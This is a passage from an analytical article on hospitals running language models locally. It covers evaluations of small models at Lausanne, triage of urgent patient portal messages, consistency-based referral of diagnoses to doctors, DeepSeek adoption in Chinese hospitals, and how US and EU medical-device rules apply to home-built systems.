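Griot and colleagues suggest checking random samples of conversations or having a second model look for unsafe answers. If one answer in 100 contained a serious error, a reviewer would have to read 299 random answers, about 8% of a month's messages in Brussels, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At five minutes per answer, this would take a clinician about 25 hours, and reliably estimating the error rate would take longer.

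Before switching to a new model, the hospital tests it on the MedQA exam questions and on the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of experienced physicians then tries it in practice, and the hospital adopts or rejects it on their advice. MedQA is the weakest of these checks because it doesn't test whether a model can read a long record in French. The hospital's own tasks are much more likely to expose a bad update. The software records which version produced each answer.

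### Small models in Lausanne

Few hospitals have a server like the one in Brussels. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026), researchers at the University Hospital of Lausanne used three older graphics cards with 24 GB each to test six open-weight models on real French-language patient data. The models, which have 8 to 24 billion parameters, were Mistral Small, Phi-4, Falcon3, Llama 3.1 and two medical models from the Meditron3 family.

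| Task | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find two planted sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 99.81% for Llama 3.1 and 99.71% for Mistral Small |
| Find names, dates and other identifying details | 3,687 records | Best models 0.33 to 0.34 |
| Find immune-related side effects of cancer treatment | 400 discharge letters | Best model, Phi-4, 0.35 |
| Translate from French to English | 20 discharge letters | Phi-4 ranked highest |
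| Summarise for health professionals | 40 discharge letters | Best model, Llama 3.1, 0.169 for word overlap |
| Rewrite for patients | 14 discharge letters | Ratings mostly from dissatisfied to neutral |
| Suggest diagnoses and treatment | Patient cases | Ratings mostly from dissatisfied to neutral |

The scores for identifying details and side effects are averages of the F1 for each category, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A good summary that uses different words can also get a low word-overlap score. No model did consistently well on the clinicians' ratings, and that result is harder to attribute to the scoring method.

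The paper concludes that small models are feasible for simple retrieval but inadequate for clinical decision support. The retrieval finding is quite narrow. The planted sentences gave the name and colour of a dinosaur, and nothing else in a discharge letter resembles them. Finding a patient's current dose among several earlier ones is harder, because the wrong answers look like the right one. The low score on side effects is probably a better guide to how well the models extract clinical facts.

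A small fine-tuned model can fix some of the failures. RoBERTa, a much older and smaller language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to find identifying details, scored 0.94 on that task. Medical training did not reliably help. Reviewers found invented content in 55% of the translations by the medical version of Phi-4, while ordinary Phi-4 ranked first.

The Lausanne researchers gave the six models instructions but no worked examples, search or tools, so the models lacked most of the help that a structured procedure could give. All six are small and date from early 2025 or before, and the largest is about a tenth the size of the Brussels model. The result still matters for a hospital with modest hardware, because models of this size did poorly at reading real cancer records even with MedDEx's rules.

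### Screening patients' messages for emergencies

The number of messages American patients sent their doctors through online portals more than doubled between 2020 and 2025, and clinic visits did not fall to compensate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. Medical assistants or care coordinators usually read the messages first, but clinics that serve poorer patients often lack such staff, as *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* explains. An urgent message can therefore wait in a long queue of routine ones.

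In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Mass General Brigham tested whether six language models could pick out urgent patient portal messages. *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* (Bruce, 2026) reports that 134 of the 1,303 test messages were urgent. One locally run model matched the cloud models overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5, a cloud model, missed none of the urgent messages. The other cloud models included GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini, and the local ones included versions of Meta's Llama 4, according to *LLMs Triage Urgent Patient Portal Messages Match Cloud Performance* (Yesil, 2026).

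Two models with the same overall accuracy can differ in how often they make the most serious errors. Suppose one model misses no urgent messages and wrongly flags 60 routine ones, while another misses five urgent messages and wrongly flags 55 routine ones. Both make 60 errors and are right 95.4% of the time. The comparison has to include both kinds of error, because a program that flagged every message would also miss no urgent ones.

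A model that misses a few urgent messages in a test could miss hundreds in a year of use. Another study at Mass General Brigham, described in Medical Economics, covered messages that 511,020 adults sent to its primary care staff from 2021 to 2023. Each adult sent at least one, so the staff received at least 170,000 messages a year, and probably several times that. The lower figure is 131 times the number in the test. At that volume, if the mix of messages is the same, a model that missed one urgent message in the test would miss about 131 a year, and one that missed three would miss almost 400. The 60 false alarms in the example would become about 7,800.

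GPT-5 caught all 134 urgent messages in the test, but it might also miss some in practice. A model that misses 2.2% of urgent messages would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 134, and at that rate it would miss around 385 a year. The yearly estimates assume that about one message in ten is urgent, as in the test. If the researchers deliberately included extra urgent messages, the real numbers would be lower.

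The harm from a miss depends on how staff use the flags. If they still read every message the same day and use the flags only to move some to the front, a missed message waits about as long as it does now. If a clinic relies on the flags and leaves unflagged messages until later, a patient whose message was missed is worse off than before. Yesil therefore argues that clinicians have to verify the sorting.

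Missed messages may also be more common for some groups of patients than for others. In the study that Medical Economics describes, clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with the clinician's last name and to 25.7% of those without a greeting. Writing style explained about half of the gap in replies between patients from historically marginalised groups and other patients, while content explained almost none. A language model might react to style in the same way, so a hospital should count missed messages separately for each patient group.

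### Answering half the cases and referring the rest

A system can also estimate its own reliability and pass doubtful cases to a doctor. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, a study in *Nature Medicine*, tests this with an agent that runs entirely on local hardware. One model plays the physician, questioning a second model that plays the patient and using tools to request examinations, blood tests, scans and other results from a benchmark's records. The physician model then gives a diagnosis with its reasoning.

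*On-Premise Clinical AI Reaches High Diagnostic Accuracy* (Yesil, 2026) reports that its agent was right in 90.04% of cases on a test with seven diseases and 83.8% on one with four. The four-disease test appears to be the Munich test on which Llama 2 scored at most 54.9% when it had to request the evidence. If so, local models have improved a great deal.

The researchers compared three possible signs of a reliable answer: the probabilities inside the model, the language it used, and whether it reached the same diagnosis when it repeated the case. A simple measure of the last is:

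consistency = number of runs that gave the most common diagnosis ÷ total number of runs

If nine of ten runs end in appendicitis, consistency is 0.9. In the study, consistency separated right from wrong diagnoses with an area under the curve of 0.860, meaning that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has higher consistency than a randomly chosen incorrect one about 86% of the time. With a threshold of 0.90, the system kept 49.4% of the cases, was right in 98.9% of those, and referred the rest.

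If these figures come from the seven-disease test, the results for 1,000 patients would be as follows.

| | Kept by the system | Referred to a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 489 | 412 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 5 | 94 |
| Total | 494 | 506 |

The threshold sends nearly all the errors to a doctor, but the system was right in four-fifths of the referred cases. Doctors could therefore trust its answers too readily (automation bias) and miss some of the 94 errors.

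To set a threshold, a hospital can run the system on its past cases, sort them by consistency, and see how accuracy and the number of referrals change as the threshold rises. It then has to confirm the threshold on different cases, because the results will look too good on the cases used to choose it. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) plots accuracy on the cases that an agent called Decision2Care keeps against the share of cases it keeps. Such a curve is more useful than a single point because hospitals differ in how many doctors they have for reviews.

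The best point on the curve depends on what errors and reviews cost. Referring a case is worthwhile if:

chance that the system is wrong × chance that the doctor corrects it × harm of the error > cost of the review

If the doctor corrects 80% of errors and an uncorrected error is as bad as 100 extra reviews, the system should refer any case with more than a 1.25% chance of being wrong. The cases the system kept in the study were wrong 1.1% of the time on average, and those just above the threshold were probably wrong more often, so a threshold of 0.90 might be slightly too low. If an uncorrected error were only as bad as ten extra reviews, the system could keep any case with up to a 12.5% chance of being wrong. A hospital would therefore want a stricter threshold for a suspected heart attack than for a minor infection.

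A consistency check misses mistakes that a model makes on every run. Gemma 4 31B never changed an answer between runs in Munim's radiology test, so a consistency threshold would have kept all 207 cases, including the 28 that it got wrong. The same problem could occur with a patient whose disease is not among the seven in the benchmark, if every run picks the most similar of those seven. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes choosing cases for review by whether the evidence is sufficient, which could catch a confident diagnosis that lacks an essential test.

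Yesil's claim that the system can safely take over roughly half of the diagnostic workload is too optimistic. The cases the system keeps are presumably the easier ones, which take doctors less time, and the referred cases still need a full assessment. Repeating each case also multiplies the computation. The test used past records from a single source, with no real doctors or delays, so a hospital would first have to run the system alongside its normal practice and compare the results.

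### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

The largest deployment of open-weight models in medicine has been in China. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which performed close to the best proprietary models of the time. Within months, hundreds of Chinese hospitals announced that they had installed DeepSeek's models.

Tien Yin Wong of Tsinghua University and his co-authors asked in *JAMA* that spring whether this was happening too fast and too soon. They warned that DeepSeek's models can produce plausible but false statements, that doctors might come to rely on them too much, and that many hospitals lack the staff and systems to keep a local installation secure.

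There was little evidence from Chinese patients given how quickly hospitals were adopting the models. Yang and colleagues tested DeepSeek's models on 50 records, 48 from nine large tertiary hospitals and two from a smaller, secondary hospital. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about smaller hospitals, where errors could do the most harm because there are fewer specialists to notice them.

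Smaller hospitals may also run a different model under the R1 name. The full R1 needs a server roughly like the one in Brussels, whereas the smaller R1-Distill models fit on cheaper hardware. The R1-Distill models did badly in Zhan's tests when they had to gather the evidence themselves, so a result for the full model isn't a reason to trust them.

### Who answers for a home-built system

A hospital that downloads a model and writes the software around it has no vendor to certify the result. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let that professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. It must not analyse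 medical images or signals.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on applying these conditions in January 2026. The agency now tolerates software that offers a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law still includes the condition on independent review.

An assistant like the one in Brussels arguably meets that condition when it lists its sources and a doctor has time to read them. But the sources show only what information the model had available, and its written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. A rule executor makes the basis for an answer much easier to review, because a doctor can see which facts the model extracted and which rule the program applied to them.

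Referral systems and message screening fit the exclusion less well. If the agent from the *Nature Medicine* study closed half of its cases by itself, no professional would review its recommendations in those cases, and the system would fall outside the exclusion however clear its explanations were. Message screening has a similar problem, because staff have no recommendation to review when the model doesn't flag a message.

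The EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a health institution make and use its own devices without the outside certification that a commercial product of the same risk would need. The Brussels hospital notified its assistant to the Belgian medicines agency under this provision, and Griot and colleagues place it in class IIa, a medium-risk category. The hospital must meet the general safety requirements and run a quality management system. It must also justify in writing why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs equally well, which will get harder as vendors certify more assistants. The hospital can't transfer the device to another institution under this provision, so a smaller hospital can't simply take over the Brussels system.

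The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, but these don't apply to medical devices until August 2027 at the earliest. The Act treats a medical device as high-risk if it needs an outside assessment. In-house devices don't, so the hospital may be exempt. Griot and colleagues prepared for the duties anyway by documenting the system's intended use and known limits, and through version control, user training and monitoring.

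An explicit procedure makes much of this paperwork easier. A hospital can document a fixed sequence of steps, test each one after an update, and have ordinary code count how often the model leaves a field blank or the program refers a case. The European rules for in-house devices also require the hospital to review experience from clinical use and correct any faults. In Brussels, where users rate fewer than 1% of answers, that means paying someone to read the rest, or at least a sample.
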